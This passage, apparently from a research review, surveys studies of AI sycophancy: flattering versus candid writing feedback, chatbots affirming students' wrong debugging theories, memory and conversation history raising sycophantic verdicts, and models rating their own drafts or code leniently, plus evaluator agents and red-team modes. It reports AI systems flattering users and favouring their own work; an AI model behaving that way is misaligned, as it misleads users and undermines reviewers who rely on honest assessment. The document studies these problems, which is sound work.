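GPT-5.6-Sol graded every email from 0 to 5 on the TOEFL scale, without information about which assistant the writer had used or whether the email was a first or final draft.

| Version | Words added in revision | Average gain in quality | Final quality compared with default (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.7 | 0.34 | +0.03 (−0.13 to 0.18) |
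| Default | 8.9 | 0.29 | – |
| Soft-sycophantic | 6.7 | 0.32 | +0.04 (−0.12 to 0.20) |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.8 | 0.24 | +0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19) |

(The last column adjusts for the quality of the first draft and for which email it was.)

People with the objective assistant added about eight more words than people with the soft-sycophantic one, a difference too large to be due to chance. They also seemed to change more of the text overall, but that difference could be due to chance. Final quality was similar in all four groups, though the intervals include a 0.18-point advantage for the objective version, which would be more than half of the average gain.

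The study doesn't rule out that flattery harms writing. The emails were routine complaints, and 64% of the participants rated their own English as advanced, so there was little for candid feedback to correct. The feedback rules may also have made the four versions of the assistant more alike, because they told every version to help by identifying problems, even the one ordered never to criticise. Naveed and Fain measured the bias towards a user's own work in a separate test. The emails couldn't show that bias directly, because the system prompt always told the assistant that the draft was the participant's own. Naveed and Fain also don't report how positive the comments on the emails were.

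Biased advice may also do less damage than its wording suggests. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on a decision problem, talked to an AI, and then decided. The AI framed its advice to suit each person's initial leaning, yet their decisions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A sycophantic reply can still contain information that the user didn't have. An assistant might call an email excellent but mention that it never asks for a refund date, and the writer would then add that request.

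Feedback can make a measurable difference when there is more to improve. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a large university course, in which 354 students revised essays that required subject knowledge. Some got comments that teaching assistants wrote alone, and others got comments from teaching assistants who could accept, edit or discard AI suggestions. The second group's revisions were better. Unlike the email study, this trial involved harder work, a detailed marking scheme and a person who screened the AI's comments, so it doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

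### Does it help to stop the assistant from writing?

The email study can't show whether limiting the assistant to feedback made a difference, because every participant had an assistant that only gave feedback. Naveed and Fain would have needed a comparison group whose assistant could rewrite the email. They also had no group that revised without an assistant, so the average gain of 0.30 points may not be due to the AI, since people often improve an email when they reread it twice.

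The closest evidence comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), in which people wrote essays with or without a language model. Those who used the model only to look things up or get advice rated their essays much as people without a model did. Those who relied on it heavily for the writing found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them. People seem to have chosen how they used the model, and someone with a strong voice and clear ideas may be less inclined to hand over the writing.

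The arrangement could also affect the AI's judgment, not only the writer's sense of ownership. When *Pander Score* repeated its test with prompts that gave the model an instruction, every model became much more likely to go along with claims that it would dispute in conversation. Nobody has tested this on drafts, but if they work the same way, an assistant asked to polish a founder's revenue section might accept the assumption about cancellations without comment, while one allowed only to give feedback might object to it.

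When an assistant only comments on a draft, the writer has to do all the revising and may do it worse than the AI would. In the study by Sharmin and colleagues, students' mathematical problems improved far more when the model generated rewritten versions than when it generated only questions.

### Lower ratings for the objective assistant

Naveed and Fain's other participants discussed three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. They gave their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each conversation, then rated the assistant on five-point scales.

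The objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the default on respect for the participant's viewpoint, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions on respect and satisfaction. Participants still rated it well above the midpoint, with averages between 3.66 and 3.76.

People changed their opinion in about 37% of conversations, with little difference between the four groups. Confidence fell in 13.9% of conversations with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default, although the evidence for a difference between the four groups became borderline after correction for multiple tests. It's hard to say whether the drop was good, because on a question like the four-day week, a person may have been too sure before the conversation, or may have had good reasons that the assistant talked them out of.

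For the same reason, the ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The topics had no right answers, so participants couldn't notice that the objective version was more accurate under pressure. The questionnaire also asked whether the assistant had treated several perspectives fairly and helped people think more deeply. An objective assistant might have scored better on those questions, but the published comparisons cover only respect, satisfaction and trust.

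These ratings don't directly measure how people feel about feedback on drafts either, and the writing study had no comparable survey. People may well welcome a correction to an email more than a challenge to their politics, because the correction helps them get their headphones replaced.

### Novices who liked both assistants

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, found no such penalty for candour. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, but weren't experts, to repair two machine-learning programs, one that predicted income and one that predicted wine quality. Each program had four planted errors, and the students used a different chatbot for each.

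The researchers built both chatbots on GPT-4.1, in two stages:

1. A first model, which knew the planted errors, read the student's message and listed the student's probable beliefs and misconceptions.
2. A second model received that list and answered the student. In the sycophantic version, it had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs and never correct them. In the other version it had no such instructions, and the list alone was enough to make it correct mistakes.

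With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the score improvement that repairing all of a program's errors would have given. With the sycophantic one they achieved about 5%, which was no better than nothing. Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often, but with the sycophantic one they spent 47% of their working time making wrong changes on its advice, compared with 3% with the other.

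Yet participants gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews, 17 of the 24 described no difference related to sycophancy, and 12 of those had noticed no difference at all. Some blamed the poor results on their own questions. Participants still showed some awareness of what had happened. They rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, for engaging them in the task and for how much they thought the program had improved.

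Honest advice can still fail, as it did with one student who believed that the income model couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere) because it used only six features. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was overfitting, but the student didn't make the suggested repair and rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had insisted on the point. This is underreliance, as it would be if a founder read "your forecast leaves out cancellations" and concluded that the assistant didn't understand the business.

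The experiment exaggerates the gap between real assistants. The researchers told one chatbot never to correct anyone and gave the other a list of the student's mistakes, which no ordinary assistant gets. They also encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with.

Both chatbots could also write code, which may partly explain why sycophancy harmed the students' work but not the emails. When a student had a wrong theory, the sycophantic chatbot agreed and supplied the code to carry it out. An assistant that only gives feedback can't do that, even if it praises a bad idea. This is only a guess, because the tasks differ in many other ways. An experiment could test it by giving people either sycophantic or candid assistants and letting half of each kind write as well as comment.

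### Disagreement or coldness

Sample size may explain part of the difference in ratings. With 24 participants, Bo and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate preference for one chatbot. But their students used both chatbots and could compare them, while each of Naveed and Fain's participants used only one version, so one might have expected the students to show the stronger preference.

The tasks also gave people different reasons to mind being contradicted. A student told that the data needs rescaling loses nothing and can try the fix immediately, but a person who supports a ban on plastics and gets a series of objections may feel that the assistant is arguing with them.

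People may also have marked down Naveed and Fain's objective assistant for sounding curt, since it had instructions to be brief, direct and sparing with praise. Bo and colleagues' less sycophantic chatbot had no such instructions, and the example they print begins "Great idea" before it corrects the student. Neither experiment varied tone separately from candour.

Other researchers have tried to separate agreement from tone, and they find that people like agreement for its own sake. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave three chatbots the same instructions about tone and changed only whether they affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or challenged them. After talking to all three about a personal situation, 54.6% of 500 people most wanted to continue with the one that affirmed them. They tended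 to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a more human-like style clearly raised only moral trust, so the higher ratings they found for sycophantic advice also seem to come from its content.

However, some kinds of agreement can reduce people's trust in a model. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, had 100 people do a task with a language model. Those whose model agreed with false claims relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards. False statements of fact may be easier to catch than an overly generous opinion of an email.

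Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and praise independently. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted to their view or kept presenting both sides, in either a praising or a neutral tone. Presenting both sides irritated people more, and the tone made no clear difference to that. But tone did affect how genuine the chatbot seemed, on a seven-point scale:

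| Chatbot's stance | Praising tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the user's view | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Kept presenting both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot agreed with participants, praise made it seem insincere, and several compared it to a "yes man". When it kept to a balanced position, praise seems to have helped. The objective assistant in the opinion study was closest to the bottom right cell, because it used a plain tone and did not change its position to agree with people. Participants might have rated it higher if it had said what was sound in their argument before disputing the rest. The differences are small, though, and participants barely noticed the change in tone, rating the praising chatbot 4.97 for warmth and encouragement and the neutral one 4.81. The balanced chatbot also presented both sides of a public debate, which is gentler than telling someone that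 their own forecast is wrong.

No single tone is likely to suit everyone. Several of the students whom Bo and colleagues interviewed had learned to treat a chatbot's cheerful agreement as a sign that the answer might be wrong, and one would "rather have the chatbot be rude". Two others said a friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions.

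## Moving the evaluation to a new conversation or another model

People often ask an assistant to judge a draft that it helped write. Suppose the founder spent an afternoon writing the business plan with Claude and told it several times that customers never cancel. The founder could ask "Is this plan ready for investors?" in the same conversation, paste the plan into a new conversation, or give it to another company's model with a written rubric (a list of criteria to mark as met or not met).

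| Where the founder asks | Bias this removes | Bias that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation that produced the plan | None | The founder's earlier remarks, stored memories, leniency towards the model's own work |
| In a new conversation, with memory switched off | Earlier remarks, memories, and the signs that the model wrote the plan | The model's taste for its own style, its blind spots, a general lean towards approval |
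| With a different model, in a new conversation and with a rubric | The same, plus the writing model's taste for its own style and some of its blind spots | Errors that models share, a general lean towards approval |

None of these arrangements helps if the founder adds "I think it's ready" to the request, because that sentence travels with the plan.

### Two weeks of chat before the question

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how earlier conversation affects an AI's verdict. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Each student sent an average of 90 queries in one continuous conversation.

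The researchers then put ten personal dilemmas to five models. The dilemmas came from Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, and each ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no context and with three kinds of context:

- the participant's own two weeks of conversation
- a short memory profile distilled from that conversation, along with an instruction to personalise the reply
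- synthetic conversations of the same length about facts and writing tasks, with nothing about the user

GPT-4o classed a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300 replies, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the user's own conversation | Change with a memory profile |
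|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

(The changes are regression estimates. Strictly, they apply to participants who were neither men nor liberals, but neither trait made a significant difference.)

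Gemini cleared the user in about three out of ten replies without a memory profile and about three out of four with one. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. Consistent with this, the synthetic conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, although they contained nothing personal.

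GPT 5.1 is the clearest case where context did not increase sycophancy, but even without context it said the user was not at fault in 41% of replies. Starting a new conversation can't remove a bias that is present in every conversation. Llama's results are less reliable because its output was gibberish with some contexts, and the researchers had to discard 38% of the participants' conversations for that model.

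A second test, on political explanations, gave a more limited result. Participants rated how closely explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini reflected their own views. Access to the conversation made no significant difference by itself. Ratings rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale only when the model had correctly inferred the participant's politics.

The founder's conversation is about the plan and includes an afternoon of enthusiasm for it, whereas the students' conversations were mostly about things other than the dilemmas. That history could bias the verdict more than an unrelated one does, but it could also make the verdict better informed. This experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

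### A new conversation can still carry a memory

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can store facts about a user and insert them into later conversations, so opening a new chat doesn't guarantee a fresh evaluation and may even be worse than staying in the old one. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception, then asked a question to which the misconception suggested a wrong answer. The model received the question alone, after the full conversation, or with notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from that conversation.

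They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong option. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time after the full conversation and 18.1% to 41.2% of the time with notes, depending on the memory system. On science and medical questions, the rates were lower, at 1.1% after the full conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with notes. If business plans work similarly, a stored belief would distort a judgment of the pitch more than it would distort a check of the arithmetic.

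Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which can keep what the user claimed and lose the assistant's correction. With one system, Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's misconception and 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it, but only 6.9% when the user had conceded the point. So if the founder once insisted that customers never cancel and Claude objected, the stored note might contain the claim without the objection.

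Switching memory off also discards the user's correct beliefs. When the stored belief was correct, memory systems led models to correct 72–87% of their wrong answers to moral questions and 38–43% of those to science questions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 18 models both on items where memory should make no difference and on items where a good answer needs it. The median model failed 97% of the sycophancy items, but the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that provoke failure, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best, and Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories.

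Jain and colleagues suggest showing the memory profile at the top of the chat, marking which memories a reply used and letting users turn personalisation down. They also note that a system could detect drift by comparing its reply with one produced without context. An assistant could make this comparison for the founder's request and show a warning if only the reply produced with memory described the plan as ready.

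### Do models go easy on their own drafts?

A model may be lenient towards a plan it has just written, even without memories or flattering remarks. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for bugs in real software and rate whether the fixes were correct. The models gave some ratings in the conversation that produced the fix and others in a new conversation where the fix appeared in the user's message. Software tests showed which fixes worked.

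In a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. That dropped to 92% when the model rated its fix in the next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for fixes that didn't work, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

Telling a model that it was the author had little effect. In a related test on insecure code, ratings in a new conversation typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared when the conversation showed that the model had just produced the code. This evidence suggests the founder doesn't need to hide from Claude that it wrote the plan. But Sharma and colleagues' feedback tests showed that a user saying "I wrote this" does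 affect the feedback.

A less biased reviewer doesn't necessarily find more faults. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had the same model review them. It found about 28% of the errors in the original session and 27% in a fresh one. The fresh session scored higher on F1, which also penalises false alarms, but the difference (28.6 to 27.1) could be due to chance. A second review in the same session had an F1 of 21.7, clearly worse than the fresh session.

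Song's first version reported a significant advantage over a single same-session review, but the advantage disappeared when Song averaged the runs and excluded one whose records couldn't be verified.

The two experiments' results may differ because Song planted the errors. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient when rating what they had just produced, and often showed little or no leniency when another model had produced it. If Claude left cancellations out of the forecast, its omission is more like the faulty bug fixes than Song's planted errors. But a bug fix either passes its tests or doesn't, and there is less evidence about plans and essays.

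### A second model and a written rubric

In a new conversation, the founder still gets an evaluation from a model that made the original mistake and may find the same reasoning convincing again. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 models and nine sets of questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured what a checker adds as

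gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

For example, if a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. The more similar the two models' answers were, the smaller the gain. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

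*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gave the 30 pieces with planted errors to models from OpenAI and Google. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than Claude Opus in a fresh session, but the two found partly different errors. One review from each found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Opus. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from combining models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored slightly lower than Opus did in the original session. A founder who takes the plan to a weak model therefore gets a more independent review, but it may be a less competent one.

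A rubric replaces "Is this plan ready?" with narrower questions, such as "Does the forecast include a cancellation rate?" One might expect such questions to leave little room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models as judges, partly on criteria that a program could check. They looked only at criteria that a piece of work had failed, and calculated

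favouritism = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own work ÷ rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' work

A value of 1 means no favouritism. On coding problems, most judges scored significantly above 1, and GPT-5 scored about 20. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, so that ratio is based on a small number of mistakes. On medical answers, where some criteria were subjective, GPT-5 scored 1.54 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.93, which is no clear favouritism in either direction.

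Rubrics reduced favouritism a good deal compared with asking a judge to choose between two pieces of work, but not compared with asking for a single score. Criteria about communication produced more favouritism than criteria about accuracy, so "Is the pitch persuasive?" would be a riskier item on the founder's list than the question about cancellations.

Judges were also lenient towards other models in their own family, so switching from Claude Opus to Claude Haiku doesn't change the evaluator much. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

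In newer studies, self-preference is common but not universal. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with those of humans and unrelated judges, and found self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a related model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged medical conversations. As a group, they ranked their own higher than outside judges did, but Claude Opus scored its own work more harshly than outside judges did.

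### Anthropic's experience with separate roles

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of splitting a large job between several copies of Claude. The engineer had found that agents asked to evaluate their own work confidently praised it even when it was obviously mediocre, especially on subjective tasks such as web design. To solve this, the engineer had one agent build and another evaluate.

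Separating the roles didn't make the evaluator strict. In early runs it identified real problems, then decided they weren't serious and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. According to the account, it is still much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

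For web design, the engineer wrote four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores. The engineer also gave the criteria to the builder, and its first attempts improved before it had received any feedback. Part of a rubric's benefit may therefore come from telling the writer what good work is. The founder could easily test this by giving Claude the investors' criteria before it drafts the plan.

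The engineer also asked for a program for making video games, once from a single agent and once from the full system. The single agent's program looked fine, but the games it made didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. It also included a planning agent, so the better result can't be attributed to the evaluator alone. This is also one company's report on a few projects rather than a controlled experiment. When Anthropic released a stronger model, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the model could do reliably by itself, though it still caught missing features in harder ones.

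### The same model on a website and through developer access

Most of the experiments above used developer access, which lets software send requests to a model without going through the chatbot's website. On its website, a company can use a different system prompt and add memory, moderation or rules that send requests to other models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared developer access with the website, using 57,000 replies from four models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Each request started a new conversation.

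They measured whether replies validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's description of events, or cleared the user in both versions of the same conflict, each told from a different side. Combining the four measures gives these rates:

| Model | Website | Developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
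| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Some models differed more between the website and developer access than the totals suggest. Claude softened its criticism 31 percentage points more often on the website. DeepSeek cleared both sides of a conflict less often on its website (43.0%) than through developer access (82.3%). The overall rates include some replies that may just be tactful, but clearing both sides is hard to defend because the two verdicts contradict each other.

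Klem and Peters couldn't determine which website features caused the differences, and companies can change those features at any time. The only earlier comparison they found, by Kirgis and colleagues, covered two OpenAI models and measured overt praise. GPT-4o was somewhat more sycophantic through developer access than on the website, and GPT-5 was about the same on both.

Testing a model on its website may therefore give different results from testing it through developer access, even when both use the same model name. A new conversation on Claude's website removes the founder's history but keeps any instructions Anthropic has added to the site. A company that builds a plan-reviewing tool through developer access would have to test that tool, because it may not behave like the chatbot its staff tried.

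### What the new evaluator doesn't know

A new conversation, like a rewritten question, can lose evidence, such as the founder's earlier remark that every customer has signed a three-year contract. This may have happened in Song's first experiment, where the same-session review caught 18% of the errors that depended on context and the fresh one caught 13%. Song didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance.

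However, more background doesn't always help. Song also tested a new session that received the original request along with each finished piece. It scored 23.8, compared with 28.6 for a session that received only the finished piece. That difference could also be due to chance, but it gives no reason to paste in the whole conversation. The founder would probably do better to supply the plan, the contract terms and the criteria, and leave out any opinion of the plan. Asking the AI to summarise the background in the old conversation would be easier, but the summary could bring back some of the bias the founder was trying to escape.

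Software can copy the work into a new context so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its programming tool, recommends having a separate agent review code changes in a fresh context. The reviewer receives the changes and the criteria but not the reasoning that led to the changes, and its findings go straight back to the agent that wrote the code. The guide warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so it advises limiting the reviewer to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. A chatbot could similarly offer a button that sends only the document and a rubric to a new evaluator.

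Another company's model may make the same errors as the first. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models shared more errors. Two leading models might both accept the forecast because many business plans online leave out cancellations.

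None of these studies gave people the separate evaluations and observed how they used them. If the verdicts differ, the founder has a reason to look at the forecast again, but if both models approve, the founder may check less than after a single approval. Approval from another company's model looks like confirmation even when both models have missed the same problem.

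## Red-team modes that tell the assistant to attack an idea

The founder can also get a tougher review without changing evaluators by using a red-team mode, in which the assistant looks for faults. But an assistant told to find faults tends to find them in good plans too, so the founder may learn very little from the criticism.

### Who should have to ask for criticism

Maggie Appleton, who writes about interface design, wrote a prompt telling Claude to act as a critical professor who asks pointed questions, avoids compliments and assumes the user's ideas are often shallow. She then asked a deliberately flawed question, "What did the men of the Enlightenment believe?" Claude objected that the Enlightenment was not a single school of thought and suggested narrower questions, such as how Voltaire's views on religious tolerance differed from those of his contemporaries. Appleton liked the result,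 though she admits Claude's ordinary answer is more useful to someone who wants a quick summary.

She objects that users have to set this up themselves. She argues that most don't realise they can change the default, and that they won't write a prompt that balances harshness with kindness. Her own attempts only partly worked. When she used a custom style she had saved in Claude, called Scholarly Inquisitor, the replies still praised her "sophisticated insights". She suggests a toggle marked "offer critical feedback", or a system that automatically sends some requests to a more sceptical prompt. She leaves open how that system would decide when to criticise, and what it should do when annoyed users ask for the agreeable version back. She also thinks interface changes can't solve the whole problem, which begins in training.

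Advait Sarkar, who also worked on the execution-plan experiment, goes further in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM. Sarkar wants AI to act as a "provocateur" that leaves the report to its author and asks where the argument is weak, what it assumes and whether the work is worth doing. Sarkar warns that constant criticism would frustrate people, and suggests building the challenges into working tools instead of a chat. For instance, a spreadsheet could prompt people to state the assumptions behind a projection, which would put the question about cancellations beside the founder's forecast. Sarkar concedes that designers still lack benchmarks for a provocateur and don't know how many challenges to show, or how often.

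Another proposal is a "Probe" button that would become more prominent when the model had left out opposing facts or plausible alternatives. Pressing it would start a search for contrary evidence. About a quarter of the time, or on high-stakes subjects, users would first have to guess what the search would find. The proposal is an untested sketch, and its author expects that some people would press the button to feel rigorous and then revise nothing. It also depends on the model detecting its own omissions. If the model never considered cancellations, for example, that omission would not make the button more prominent.

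### Settings and home-made modes

Chatbots have offered parts of this for some time. When Appleton wrote in 2025, Claude let users pick a style for each chat, while custom instructions in ChatGPT and Gemini applied to every conversation. A per-chat style suits the founder better, since someone who wants harsh criticism of a business plan may not want it for a birthday message. By late 2025, ChatGPT users could also choose from preset personalities. Companies change these options often, so these details go out of date quickly.

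Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, looked at what people do with such settings. They used 73 search terms related to sycophancy to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They read some of them closely and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

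About 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions for reducing sycophancy. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup tested it with deliberately weak business logic, found that it endorsed everything, and then instructed it to challenge faulty reasoning. Others asked what they were overlooking, or what their contradictions and prejudices were. One had ChatGPT save an "initiative mode" that asked follow-up questions and a plain mode that only answered. Users also shared theories about how to word instructions. One advised telling the model what to do rather than what to avoid, because in that user's experience naming a fault only drew attention to it.

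These are unverified reports of what seemed to work. Experiments have found that plain instructions against sycophancy are unreliable, and some of the forum's users thought that customising ChatGPT made it less intelligent.

About 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% raised serious concerns. People who valued the agreement often described trauma, isolation or low self-esteem, and some said it had helped them recognise abuse. A mode that looked for faults in everything they wrote would serve them badly. The percentages describe posts on one forum that matched particular words, so they don't show how many ChatGPT users feel either way.

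A critical personality may also change how an assistant sounds more than what it concludes. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of two open-weight models to push them towards the role of a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate. All three roles made the models less likely to choose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion. In one printed example, however, Gemma 2 stopped flattering the user and said "I must respectfully disagree", but chose the same answer as before. The founder could likewise get a sterner reply based on the same judgment of the plan.

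### Three weeks with an AI that challenges people

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants mostly preferred an affirming chatbot to a neutral or challenging one, also tested how people respond to a challenging AI over time. They made GPT-4o challenging by giving it a hidden opening exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to this version, a neutral one, a sycophantic one or no AI. Participants with an AI were supposed to have 12 conversations over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where easy approval could do harm.

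Compared with people who used either of the other versions, those who used the sycophantic one felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They were also more certain of their views than people who used the challenging version, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. Challenging people may therefore make them doubt their views in a way that staying neutral does not, although the study didn't examine whether the doubt was justified.

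About 84% of the people with an AI completed all 12 conversations, and the challenging version made no significant difference to that rate. However, they earned a $10 bonus for finishing.

In the separate preference test, a majority of the 500 participants chose the sycophantic version. The published test statistic implies that about 125 people chose one of the other two versions and about 102 chose the other, so either about a quarter or about a fifth of participants chose the challenging AI. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, because so many people choose to be affirmed.

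That conclusion may be a little too pessimistic for red-team modes. The chatbots were unlabelled, and participants chose based on how their conversations had gone. A founder who considers pressing "find faults" before meeting investors is choosing the mode for what it does, and might accept a less pleasant conversation to avoid embarrassment in the meeting.

### Devil's advocates in group decisions

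Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option so that the others examine it. People do this poorly when they don't believe their own arguments, and they risk annoying their colleagues. An AI has no standing in the group to lose, which is one reason researchers have tried giving it the role.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 350 people in 120 groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw an AI model's prediction. A second model, GPT-3.5, posed three critical questions at the start in some groups and joined the discussion in others. It attacked either the group's majority view or the first model's prediction.

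Only one of the four combinations, the devil's advocate that joined the discussion and attacked the AI's prediction, made groups significantly more accurate than having no devil's advocate. The advantage was small (0.135 standard deviations) and only just significant. The prediction model was right in about 56% of cases overall (62.5% for three kinds of case and 37.5% for a fourth), so objections to it were often justified. Attacking the group's own majority view, which is closer to what the founder would be asking for, made no significant difference.

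People in the most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They also rated their teammates' contributions as less useful (3.82 out of 5) than people with no devil's advocate did (4.41). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable even as it helped.

Groups can also ignore the AI. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) split 96 people into 24 groups to choose a team leader or a contractor. In each group, three people played senior employees and one played a junior. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. When GPT-4o posted a counterargument every eight messages, juniors rated the overall experience 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79 without AI. But one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just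 kind of ignored it," and about 80% of decisions in the study matched the seniors' preference.

In another version, the junior could privately send the AI an objection, which it rephrased and posted as its own. Juniors using this version felt less safe speaking up than they did without AI, and several said that the group had overlooked their points. A person's sincere objection may lose force when it appears to come from a machine set up to object. Each AI version had only 12 juniors, and the choices had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the seniors were wrong to ignore the criticism.

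Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to pick the best of three job candidates, with some facts known to only one member. In some groups, GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon. As new messages arrived, it scored how much each action would help from 0 to 100, and acted only if the highest score exceeded 70. It never saw the candidates' details. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with this help and 32.6% of groups without it.

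Most participants received a devil's advocate message, but they received other help too, so it is unclear how much the objections contributed. The measure also required a unanimous vote, which groups with the AI were much more likely to reach, so some of the gain may come from persuading the last person who disagreed. This devil's advocate objected only when it had a reason to in the discussion, whereas most red-team modes would object because someone had switched them on.

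### When the assistant objects to everything

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that always objected. In the study, 140 people sorted news items into business, entertainment or politics. They answered first, and then the AI recommended an answer, showed the evidence for and against each option, or played devil's advocate. As devil's advocate, it highlighted words that counted against the person's answer and pointed to another option, even when its own prediction matched that answer.

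In pilot tests, people working alone got about 80% of the items right, so roughly four in five objections would have been aimed at a correct answer. With an AI that was 90% accurate, people who faced the devil's advocate gave less accurate final answers than people who got a recommendation, and made more mistakes on items where the AI had the right answer. The AI was accurate enough to help them, but its role prevented it from telling them when they were right.

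The same problem affects a red-team mode that is merely too eager. Suppose half of the plans that founders submit are seriously flawed, and the mode criticises 90% of the flawed ones and 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 plans, it criticises 45 flawed ones and 40 sound ones. A founder whose plan it criticises therefore has a 45 in 85 chance of holding a flawed plan, or 53%, compared with 50% before asking. In general,

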